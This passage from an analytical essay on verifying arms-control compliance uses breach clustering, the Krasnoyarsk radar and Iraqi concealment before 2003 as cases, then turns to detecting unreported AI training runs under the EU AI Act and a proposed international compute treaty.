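This is the chance of the cluster if breaches are random, which is different from the chance that the state is innocent. The formula also treats the 8 breaches as independent. If one agency is responsible for all 7 strategic obligations and never files its paperwork, the 7 resulting breaches are evidence of only one failure.

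### Three innocent clusters

Inspectors tend to check the obligations they expect to be breached, which can make breaches look clustered. Suppose they checked all 10 strategic obligations but only 2 of the other 30, and found 7 breaches in the first group and 1 in the second. Because 10 of the 12 obligations they checked are strategic, almost any set of 8 breaches would look like a cluster. If the breaches fell at random among those 12, the chance of 7 or more being strategic would be 58 percent. To avoid this, inspectors can choose at random which obligations to check, examine each one equally thoroughly, and leave out of the calculation any breach they found through a tip-off or a targeted visit. They would still make targeted visits, since those are the best way to find breaches.

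Strategic obligations may also be harder to meet. Perhaps 12 of the 40 obligations require the ministry to track equipment that private firms own and move around, and 9 of those 12 are strategic. A ministry that fails only at this tracking will have all 8 of its breaches among those 12. If the breaches fall at random among them, there is a 24 percent chance that at least 7 will be strategic.

To account for difficulty, inspectors can pair each strategic obligation with an ordinary one that needs similar staff, legal powers and technical knowledge, provided the agreement contains enough demanding ordinary obligations. Suppose that in seven pairs the state breached only the strategic obligation, and in one pair only the ordinary one. If strategic value made no difference, a split at least this lopsided toward strategic breaches would occur about 1 time in 28. That is still suspicious, though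 far less so than 1 in 21,000. The members should rate difficulty before they see any results, so that the state's allies can't excuse its breaches by rating those obligations as hard afterward.

Profit is the third explanation that doesn't involve a plan by the state. The chips that matter most strategically are often the ones commercial customers will pay most for, so a smuggler with no interest in strategy will choose them for the markup. The importers Fisman and Wei studied evaded taxes most on the goods with the highest taxes, which shows that breaches can cluster strongly when people only want to save money.

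Inspectors can compare top-end chips with goods that are equally profitable to smuggle but have no strategic use. Suppose smugglers divert 6 percent of top-end chips, 1 percent of old ones, and 5 percent of a luxury product that offers the same profit for the same risk. Profit then explains most of the difference between the two kinds of chips, which would otherwise look strategic. For the same reason, the share of top-end chips among smuggled ones proves little by itself. Even a well-matched comparison is evidence only about the seller's motives, and a trader who wants only money may still be supplying a military laboratory.

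These explanations greatly reduce the weight of the cluster as evidence of cheating. Suppose 60 percent of states that cheat for advantage would show a cluster this strong. Suppose also that 40 percent of badly run states have one of the three innocent causes, and that it produces such a cluster half the time. About 20 percent of badly run states would then show one, and the likelihood ratio would be 3, the figure the inspectors used in the earlier example. The inspectors could raise the ratio by making the corrections.

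### Where enforcement stops

Breaches may also cluster because officials tolerate them from people they want to help. In *Forbearance*, Holland (2016) studied this in Latin American cities, where laws against street vending and squatting often go unenforced. She argues that politicians often withhold penalties on purpose, to win votes or collect rents, whereas other researchers had mostly blamed scarce resources or poor control of the bureaucracy. She also proposes ways to tell whether officials are unable or unwilling to enforce a law.

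Holland defines forbearance as intentional leniency that the government can revoke. It requires capacity, because a government cannot withhold a penalty it has no means to impose. In an earlier paper, *Voting for Forbearance* (2015), she says that enforcement is uniformly weak where a state has too few staff or too little money. The clustering test relies on this assumption. If a ministry promptly punishes some offenders but spares others who committed the same offence, a general shortage of staff does not explain the difference.

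One way to tell concealment from weak enforcement is to follow cases through the ministry and see where they stop. In an invented example, shipping records show that firms in two countries each made 200 illegal chip transfers.

| Stage | Weak ministry | Lenient ministry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officials notice the transfer | 30 | 180 |
| Investigators complete a file | 12 | 170 |
| Lawyers propose a penalty | 10 | 165 |
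| The minister approves it | 9 | 4 |

Both ministries punish very few firms, so inspectors would learn little from the final row alone. The weak ministry misses most of the transfers, but its minister approves nearly every penalty that reaches him. In the other ministry, officials do the expensive work and the minister then refuses to sign the penalties, though he could fix this without spending anything.

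A government can make leniency look like weakness by stopping enforcement at an earlier stage. Holland notes that governments may withdraw resources to make a law unenforceable, and that states which struggle with routine work sometimes manage impressive crackdowns. Inspectors should therefore find out whether the weak ministry ever had more investigators and, if so, who moved them. If the minister cut the chip unit from forty people to four one month after it first caught a national champion breaking the rules, the early stop was also deliberate.

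Forbearance can be popular, and politicians may advertise it. In Holland's survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 percent of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25 percent for one who planned to enforce it. Among more than 300 local campaign platforms in Lima, such promises were ubiquitous in poor districts. Such non-enforcement is deliberate and clustered where it wins votes, but nobody is hiding it. A cluster of breaches is therefore better evidence of a deliberate choice than of concealment, and inspectors who find one still need to check whether officials lied about it.

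### Power and capacity in the European Union

The European Commission can bring proceedings against member states that break EU law. In *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010), Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues used more than 6,300 violations to examine why some states break the law more often than others. They derived hypotheses from three approaches and then combined them. The enforcement approach predicts more violations from powerful states, which can better withstand pressure, while the management approach predicts more from states with inefficient bureaucracies. The third approach concerns legitimacy, meaning whether people accept the rules as rightful.

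Power and capacity should matter at different points in a case. An inefficient government may miss a deadline but comply once the Commission complains, whereas an obstinate one holds out even after losing in court. Börzel (2012) reports that Portugal tends to settle early, while Italy and Belgium let cases run their full course and fail to comply even after the European Court of Justice has convicted them a second time, for ignoring its first judgment. That looks like obstinacy, but it could also be inefficiency, because a bureaucracy too slow to carry out a law may also be too slow to carry out a judgment. Power, at least as measured by population, can't fully explain the differences either, because Portugal and Belgium are about the same size.

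Four members accounted for up to two-thirds of the violations, according to Börzel (2001). She also warns that no data measure the actual level of non-compliance, and that the Commission's statistics change when its enforcement strategy does. A researcher who compares members is therefore partly comparing how closely the Commission watched them, and cannot go back and inspect at random.

Breaches also seem to cluster by subject. In *Why Noncompliance?*, a review of a later book on EU law, Finke contrasts the internal market, where the compliance problem is limited, with more sensitive areas. Most member states did not comply with a scheme to resettle migrants, and euro members broke the pact that restrains their budgets. Officials who can apply thousands of market rules could probably have administered the migrant scheme, but complying would have lost their governments votes.

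### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke a central rule of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The rule required early-warning radars to stand at the country's border and face outwards. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, can warn of an attack, but some can also direct interceptors at incoming warheads. Because these radars take years to build, the rule made it likely that a state preparing a nationwide defence would be detected long before the defence was ready.

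American analysts identified the half-built radar in July 1983. A CIA imagery report judged that it was for early warning, like four other Soviet radars of its type. Others in Washington thought it was the start of a nationwide missile defence. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) quotes Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, as saying that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defence. A CIA officer, Lawrence Gershwin, agreed that an anti-missile system could use the radar's data.

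*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, sent to Ronald Reagan in the summer of 1988, enclosed a letter from twenty senators who thought the radar was meant to manage a missile battle. They argued that it would have about ten times the power of each radar the United States had planned for its nationwide defence in 1969, that it stood near important missile bases, and that its inland position lost at least six minutes of warning, which seemed strange for a warning radar.

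The first reason was weak, because lawful Soviet early-warning radars had the same basic design. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, identifies the Krasnoyarsk radar as a Daryal, the type also built at Pechora in the north and Gabala in Azerbaijan, and explains that it was meant to cover a gap to the north-east. The other two reasons depended on the assumption that Soviet planners would have put a warning radar where it would give the best warning.

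Two Soviet participants in arms control, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, say that money determined the choice of site. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by Michael Krepon, draws on their book and reports that a legal site near Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After much debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the inland site, and "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air*, a less authoritative account, adds that the difficulty of building at Pechora had discouraged the General Staff from choosing Norilsk or Yakutsk. In their own article, in *View from Russia*, Savelyev and Detinov (1993) say that the leadership had no idea what repercussions the decision would have.

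Their cover story was that the radar would track objects in space, a use the treaty exempted. Podvig points out that the radar could certainly have done that job too, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars and should have counted as one.

In an internal note, Katayev (1986), a Central Committee arms expert, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced across Soviet territory to cover the north-east. A year later, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987), in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, discussed trading the radar for American concessions over radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle its equipment if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years. They also privately denied that the Soviet Union was laying the foundation for a territorial defence. A government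 planning such a defence might have denied it even in private, but it would have had less reason to seek ten more years of a treaty that prohibited it.

These papers establish the violation better than they establish the motive for choosing the site. The evidence for the motive is the participants' account, what Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart in September 1989, and a CIA report of June 1986 that stayed secret until 2000. Shevardnadze said that the Soviet Union had built an early-warning radar there for convenience and to save money. Soviet officials had an obvious interest in seeming thrifty rather than aggressive. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that the CIA's analysts, who had no such interest, had already reached much the same conclusion. They thought the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning and was built in the wrong place because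 that site was near transport and cheaper.

In October 1989, Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar was "an open violation of ABM", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 document. Ignorance would have been a convenient excuse, but the archive makes it hard to believe.

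Inspectors applying the clustering test would have been right to suspect a deliberate breach. Matching by difficulty would have helped them see the reason for it, because the lawful site was much harder to build on. The Soviet Union could still build in the north if it was willing to pay and wait, since it had finished the radar at Pechora by 1985, though about five years late. It broke the treaty to save money. In Podvig's view, the gap it wanted to close wasn't especially dangerous, because only American submarine-launched missiles could exploit it, and they were poorly suited to a disarming first strike.

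The mistaken inference affected how far the United States might go in response. Most of Reagan's officials thought the radar was a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend some or all of the treaty. Suspension might have been prudent if the Soviet Union had been building a nationwide defence. But the radar was a badly placed warning radar, and suspension would have removed the limits on Soviet defences too. Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to declare a material breach, but both options that Powell sent him called for dismantling the radar. The United States could demand this without settling what the radar was for, and the Soviet Union agreed to it in 1989.

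## Iraq before 2003: signs of concealment without weapons

Iraq provides two tests of the four signatures. In early 1995 its government behaved as if it were hiding a biological weapons programme, and it was. In early 2003 much of the same evidence still seemed to point to hidden weapons, but the American-led forces that invaded that March found no stockpile. They also captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, so historians can compare what foreign analysts inferred with what Iraq's leaders said to one another.

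### Secret destruction in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the Gulf War early the next year. The ceasefire terms in UN Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA would oversee nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would oversee the rest. Severe economic sanctions would continue until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had complied.

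Iraq's weapons scientists advised declaring everything at once, because inspectors could go anywhere and the programmes had employed thousands of people. Hussein Kamil, who was Saddam's son-in-law and ran military industry, overruled them. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) recounts in *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture based on Iraqi and UN papers, that Kamil decided Iraq would admit only what outsiders already knew. A former inspector wrote in *Dawn* that the first declarations listed no nuclear or biological programme, and far fewer missiles and chemical weapons than the inspectors knew Iraq had.

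The nuclear part of the cover-up soon failed. Inspectors photographed a convoy of about 85 trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme, and Iraq eventually admitted the equipment's purpose. In September Iraqi officials tried to stop an inspection team from leaving a car park with documents about the programme. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat".

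Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. It secretly burned them, blew them up or poured their contents into the ground instead of handing them over. It also destroyed most of the records of how many there had been. Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted to more weapons. That August, Saddam complained to advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a history based on the captured records.

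According to Braut-Hegghammer, by 1992 inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was to account for them. But nobody could finish that work, because ashes and contaminated soil do not show how many weapons were destroyed.

### The disclosures of 1995

In early 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence of a biological programme, and Saddam's ministers argued about how to respond. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to the programme, hoping that France and Russia would then press for an end to sanctions. Kamil objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, so admitting to them would reopen every file. In July they compromised. Iraq acknowledged making biological agents in bulk but implausibly denied ever putting them into weapons.

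On 7 August Kamil defected to Jordan, where he told inspectors about biological warheads for missiles and a crash attempt to build a nuclear bomb. Officials in Baghdad, who did not know how much he would reveal, packed documents, microfiches and videotapes into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm, and hinted that inspectors should look there. A CIA retrospective quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors* concluded that this was a real attempt to disclose the programmes while saving face, and that major concealment operations ended that year. Analysts at the time instead thought it showed that Iraq was very good at hiding things and told the truth only when caught.

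### From the end of inspections to the Duelfer report

UNSCOM responded to Kamil's revelations by investigating the people and organisations that had hidden the weapons. It asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, the day before American and British air strikes began. Saddam told colleagues at a private meeting that year, "We have nothing, not even one screw," as he worried that they might think he still had hidden weapons.

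Inspectors returned in November 2002, after Resolution 1441 demanded a full new declaration. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, but no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons. The invasion began within four months of their return.

The United States then set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group, led by Charles Duelfer, published its findings in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, its section on Saddam's aims, Iraq's weapons capability was essentially destroyed in 1991, and Saddam hoped to rebuild it once sanctions ended but had no written plan. American forces later recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions, all dating from the 1980s. Iraq therefore still had some old chemical weapons, but these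 were not the active arsenal described in the case for war.

### Scoring the signatures

An analyst in May 1995 might have asked whether Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme, and in March 2003 whether it was hiding a stockpile. Using only what outsiders could have known on each date, the scores might have looked like this:

| Signature | May 1995: a hidden biological programme? | March 2003: a hidden stockpile? |
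|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Strong: officials had blocked visits and moved equipment away from inspectors | Weak: most sites were open, although Iraq's record was bad |
| Errors that favour the violator | Strong: Iraq had understated its holdings, and admitted more when confronted | Weak: weapons were unaccounted for, but secret destruction would leave the same gap |
| Unusual skill | Weak: inspectors had caught the trucks and found many documents | None seen: analysts inferred it from the lack of discoveries |
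| Clustering | Moderate: Iraq had denied its nuclear and biological programmes outright, but these were also the ones outsiders knew least about | None: inspectors were checking only for banned weapons, so they would find gaps nowhere else |

Iraq's low score for skill in 1995 was partly a mistake. Iraq had disguised its main biological weapons factory well enough that inspectors who suspected its purpose could not prove it. This left the analyst little evidence to score, as with the reactor at al-Kibar.

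The gaps in Iraq's accounts also became much less informative between 1995 and 2003. In 1995 they were informative because Iraq had denied having a biological programme at all. By 2003 Iraq had been saying for a decade that it had destroyed its weapons in secret. If that was true, some weapons would be missing from the accounts, with no surplus elsewhere to balance them. The accounts would show the same one-sided gap if Iraq had kept the weapons, so the gap did little to show whether Iraq had destroyed them.

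Many governments held on to their 1995 conclusion. This was partly reasonable, since a government that has lied repeatedly deserves less trust, but past lies about weapons don't show that the weapons still exist. In a 2006 review quoted by PJ Media (2012), the CIA admitted that its analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, and that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995. The review also faulted analysts for not looking at events from the viewpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship", according to the National Security Archive (2012), which obtained it.

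New evidence also looked worse than it was. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the UN Security Council about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Powell presented this as obstruction, but Iraq could have given that order whether or not it had nerve gas. A later Pentagon study concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread the conversation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. Braut-Hegghammer found written instructions not to mention nerve gas, issued because officials feared that inspectors would treat any trace of the term as a violation.

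### Why keep hiding things without weapons?

One reason was that telling the truth could hurt Iraq. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) writes that the government expected new admissions to make the end of sanctions less likely, but knew that continued denial would also keep them in place. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* quotes an example from Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections. If Iraq had belatedly declared a filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten, they would have asked what else it had left out. Harrer argues that years of piecemeal admissions destroyed the credibility of Iraq's more honest statements in 1996–98.

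American policy strengthened this fear. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Years after the invasion, President George W. Bush still wondered why Saddam would risk a war he was likely to lose if he had no weapons to protect. That would be puzzling if a government without weapons could expect to avoid war by cooperating. But by early 2003 senior Iraqi officials had told Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, that nothing they or he did would prevent war. They may have been right, since Bush had told an interviewer in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go.

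Disobedient subordinates also made the government look more deceptive than it was. This is a principal–agent problem, in which a leader depends on subordinates who have their own aims or do not believe his orders. Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials spent hours pleading with staff to cooperate with the inspectors, but that some still refused. Some hid documents or centrifuge designs, even in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Several senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said there were no weapons.

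In these cases, the Iraqi government could not enforce its own orders, though outsiders assumed that a dictatorship could. An inspector who dug up centrifuge plans in a scientist's garden would understandably suspect the government of hiding them, but the scientist might have been disobeying the government. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that subordinates struggled to carry out orders but argues that Iraqi mismanagement is only part of the explanation, because Iraq's opponents gave it little reason to believe that disclosure would bring relief.

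Another explanation is that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s to protect the organisations that kept Saddam alive and in power. Some of the security services that had hidden weapons documents also guarded him, so inspectors investigating how they moved files might also learn how they protected him. In October 1998 a US law made his overthrow official policy, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that the US had gathered intelligence through UNSCOM. The transparency–security trade-off gives a leader in that position reason to block such inspections whether or not he has weapons.

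The security services were also hiding that they had tested biological agents on political prisoners, and officials discussing what to disclose said they wanted to avoid another Nuremberg. At the time, the Washington Institute listed UNSCOM's investigation of Saddam's security forces among his probable motives for disrupting inspections, along with a desire to preserve whatever unconventional weapons he could. The investigation was enough to explain much of the obstruction, but Saddam could also have been trying to preserve weapons.

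### Did Saddam want his enemies to wonder?

An older explanation is deterrence by doubt, the theory that Saddam left it unclear whether he had weapons in order to frighten Iran and other enemies. The Duelfer report provides its main support. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam saw Iran as his chief enemy and thought the UN's inconclusive findings made Iran more cautious. His cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid said Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak. The theory also explains why Iraq would resist revealing that it had disarmed, even though the sanctions were so damaging.

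But the same witnesses weaken the case that Saddam was bluffing. Al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and a former minister said he never spoke openly about bluffing. Duelfer's team warned that detainees had reason to protect themselves from prosecution. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence of a secret policy from the captured records. Saddam insisted in private that Iraq had no banned weapons, but this does not disprove a bluff, because he would have known they did not exist even if he was bluffing.

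A better test comes from early 2002, when Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British accusations. A government relying on doubt about its weapons as a deterrent would have had an obvious reason to refuse. Braut-Hegghammer found that the objections were mainly that publication might violate non-proliferation treaties, expose former suppliers or reveal details of Iraq's missiles. Only the concern about missiles resembles deterrence, and it was about protecting weapons Iraq actually had.

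The location of the obstruction also suggests that Saddam was mainly protecting his regime's security. The confrontations of 1997 and 1998 came after inspectors had begun seeking access to palaces and security organisations. If he had mainly wanted to deter enemies by creating doubt about his weapons, he could have obstructed inspectors at former factories and ammunition depots. Blocking access to a palace also creates doubt, though, so the location does not rule out a bluff.

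The theory also has less independent confirmation than it seems. UN inspectors suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq might fear looking weak to Iran, and Braut-Hegghammer notes that some of the same people took part in the post-war investigation. Fear of admitting past deception best explains the early lies, and concern for regime security best explains the disputes of the late 1990s. Disobedience accounts for some of the failures in 2002 and 2003. Saddam may have welcomed Iran's uncertainty, but the evidence that he obstructed inspectors to create it is weak.

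### What was hidden, and when?

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was violating the UN's demands more to keep its options open than to hide past misconduct. This was sensible then, because inspectors had recently photographed the trucks. But Braut-Hegghammer finds that analysts never seriously revisited the judgement as Iraq disclosed more. They kept finding evidence that Iraq was hiding something, but the important question was what it was still hiding by then.

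Suppose an analyst in late 2002 gives a 60 percent probability to a hidden stockpile, 30 percent to hidden files or security secrets without a stockpile, and 10 percent to disorder alone. The signs of hiding are 80 percent likely under either kind of concealment and 20 percent likely under disorder. Given these signs, the analyst should raise the probability that Iraq is hiding something from 90 to 97 percent. But the probability of a stockpile rises only from 60 to 65 percent, because a government hiding only files or security secrets is just as likely to produce them.

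Analysts also risked counting the same cause several times. The missing records, the gaps in the weapons accounts and the officials' evasive answers about who had destroyed the weapons all resulted from the secret operation of 1991 and the security services that carried it out. As the earlier calculation for dependent evidence shows, each new sign should have added much less to the case than the one before it.

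Inspections that find nothing, on the other hand, can help analysts tell whether Iraq is hiding a stockpile or only old files. In the invented example, suppose inspectors would miss a real stockpile 30 percent of the time. If they search and find nothing, the probability that one exists should fall from 65 to 36 percent. An analyst who thinks Iraq is skilful enough to make inspectors miss it 90 percent of the time would lower the probability only to 62 percent. The reputation Iraq gained in 1995 did so much harm because no inspection can change the minds of analysts who treat every empty warehouse as proof of expert hiding.

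Before the invasion, the Washington Institute warned that governments might lose the will to keep monitoring Iraq if inspectors returned and found few weapons. This was a reasonable political concern, but finding few weapons would also have been evidence that few existed. The institute had some reason to distrust inspections, because the IAEA had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. But inspectors gained much wider rights of access after the Gulf War, so that failure was a poor guide to how much they would miss in 2003. Finding nothing was stronger evidence against a large arsenal than against a small cache, which inspectors could still have missed.

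Finally, governments asked Iraq for proof that it could no longer provide. It could not recover the records it had destroyed or show exactly how many weapons it had burned. Iraq had caused this problem, and other states were entitled to hold the original deception against it. But it would have been unable to produce the records whether or not it had kept weapons, so their absence in 2003 reflected what officials had done in 1991 and was very weak evidence of what the country still possessed.

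In early 2003 Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, proposed ways to settle some of the remaining questions. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Blix thought these could work within months, although they could not have produced a complete count. When a complete count is impossible, inspectors should ask for evidence that an honest government could still supply, such as access to destruction sites and to the people who worked there. A compute agreement could avoid much of this problem by requiring inspectors to record the serial numbers of chips a state plans to scrap and then watch it scrap them.

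## Unreported training runs

Inspectors can't call a training run unreported until they know who had to report it, to whom and by when. The European Union's AI Act already specifies this for some models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risks, which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, without delay and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risks even if nobody notified it.

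The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this deadline can fall before training ends. Firms set aside chips for a large run in advance, so they should estimate its total compute before it starts and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A firm that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking the compute it actually uses. According to the guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

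The Act applies to developers that put models on the European market. A government that trained a model for its own use and never supplied it commercially in Europe would have no duty to notify. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty that would bind governments. They imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, but concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

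| Size of run in FLOP | EU law | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No notification | No report |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | No notification | The state reports the run before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ | No notification | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Above $10^{25}$ | The developer notifies the Commission | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

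Under the draft, a report would include the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. States would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and would update the register at least every 90 days.

Two clauses in the draft affect how inspectors would judge intent. Under one, the parties would assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. This would spare inspectors an argument about the purpose of a secret run, but it would also apply to a company whose run went unreported because a ministry lost the form. The assumption could be as wrong as the one many American officials made about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The other clause requires a government that discovers a run above the limits to halt and report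 it. An honest government could show good faith by complying, and inspectors could check what it did after discovering the run.

### How long a run takes

The Commission's guidelines estimate a run's size by multiplying the number of chips $N$, the time they run in seconds $L$, each chip's peak speed $H$ and the share of that speed it achieves on average $U$:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

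With 10,000 H100s at $10^{15}$ FLOP a second each and 40 percent utilisation, the cluster performs $4\times10^{18}$ FLOP a second. It therefore reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP in

$$L=\frac{10^{25}}{4\times10^{18}}=2.5\times10^{6}\text{ seconds}\approx 29\text{ days}$$

The same sum gives these times for other clusters:

| H100s | To reach $10^{22}$ | To reach $10^{24}$ | To reach $10^{25}$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
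| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

The two-week deadline starts when a company knows it will pass the European threshold. If the deadline started only when a company passed the threshold, one with 100,000 H100s could finish training before it expired. Inspectors who visit once a quarter could also miss a 29-day run.

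Inspectors can check a company's reported chip-hours without examining the chips. Training a language model often takes about $6PD$ floating-point operations (FLOP), where $P$ is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens. If a company reports too few chip-hours, the size of the model and its training data may reveal the discrepancy.

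### Finding a run that nobody declared

An undeclared training run can take place in a data centre that inspectors know about or in one they don't. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems, because a state that has declared all its data centres can still lie about what their chips were used for.

At a known site, inspectors can try to account for all the chips' time. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A state with 60,000 H100s has 43 million H100-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use 16 percent of them. If inspectors can account for chip time to within 10 percent, they should notice the missing hours. If their error is 20 percent, the run could be hidden among ordinary commercial work. Outside observers would see no difference, because the building is always busy. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of accounting will be difficult, partly because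 rival states would need a computer they both trust for rerunning samples of the declared work.

Scher and Thiergart would rather find hidden sites by tracking chips than by searching for buildings. Few companies make the chips, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to find, and several can work together as one. Chips missing from an inventory may be a sign of a hidden cluster, but they don't prove that one exists.

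The existing inventory has large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. That limit isn't very reassuring, since one percent of a million chips would be enough for the month-long run.

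Satellite images are most useful for large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the heat. It can fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but a row of cooling towers would look odd there, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

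Electricity records could also help inspectors find AI chips in constant use, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices. But even at 10 megawatts, smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and several hundred or more ordinary data centres also draw steady power. At 100 kilowatts, millions of commercial customers are of similar size. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which the host government could prevent.

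Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. They acknowledge that this figure depends on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His program for recognising data centres found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This shows that outsiders can find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but four misses are too few to establish where detection stops. Intelligence agencies may do better than a researcher with public data. Scher and colleagues also think agencies could probably find sites of about 10,000, but are unsure about sites of 1,000.

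The figure applies much less to a state trying to hide its chips. Clymer's program looked for ordinary data centres, whose owners had no reason to disguise their cooling equipment the way Syria disguised its reactor. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what is possible under active concealment as highly uncertain. They say nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Failing to find a data centre of 10,000 H100s is therefore reasonable evidence that no careless violator has one, but weak evidence about careful violators.

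An unreported training run is even harder to find when it is spread across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the 2025 draft left this possible, because inspectors who found one site might be unable to connect it to the others, and its owner could deny wrongdoing. MIRI has since tightened the rule on which clusters states must register. It argues that such a network would need so many sites and technicians that somebody would reveal it.

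People may be the best source of evidence, because a secret run needs engineers. In a hypothetical case where 200 people know about a run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. A government can lower both figures by choosing loyal staff, or people whose families it can threaten.

The verification papers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests improving the chances of success by offering whistleblowers rewards and their families asylum. He cites the American financial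 regulator as a model for the rewards. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Once someone discloses an unreported training run, inspectors need access. Scher proposes international search warrants, approved by a judge the host country has agreed to, to look for the records that researchers usually keep of their experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections that the host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one. Scher concedes that clusters of fewer than about 8 H100-equivalents are effectively undetectable. They are far too small for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but large enough for useful research.

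### Models that seem too good

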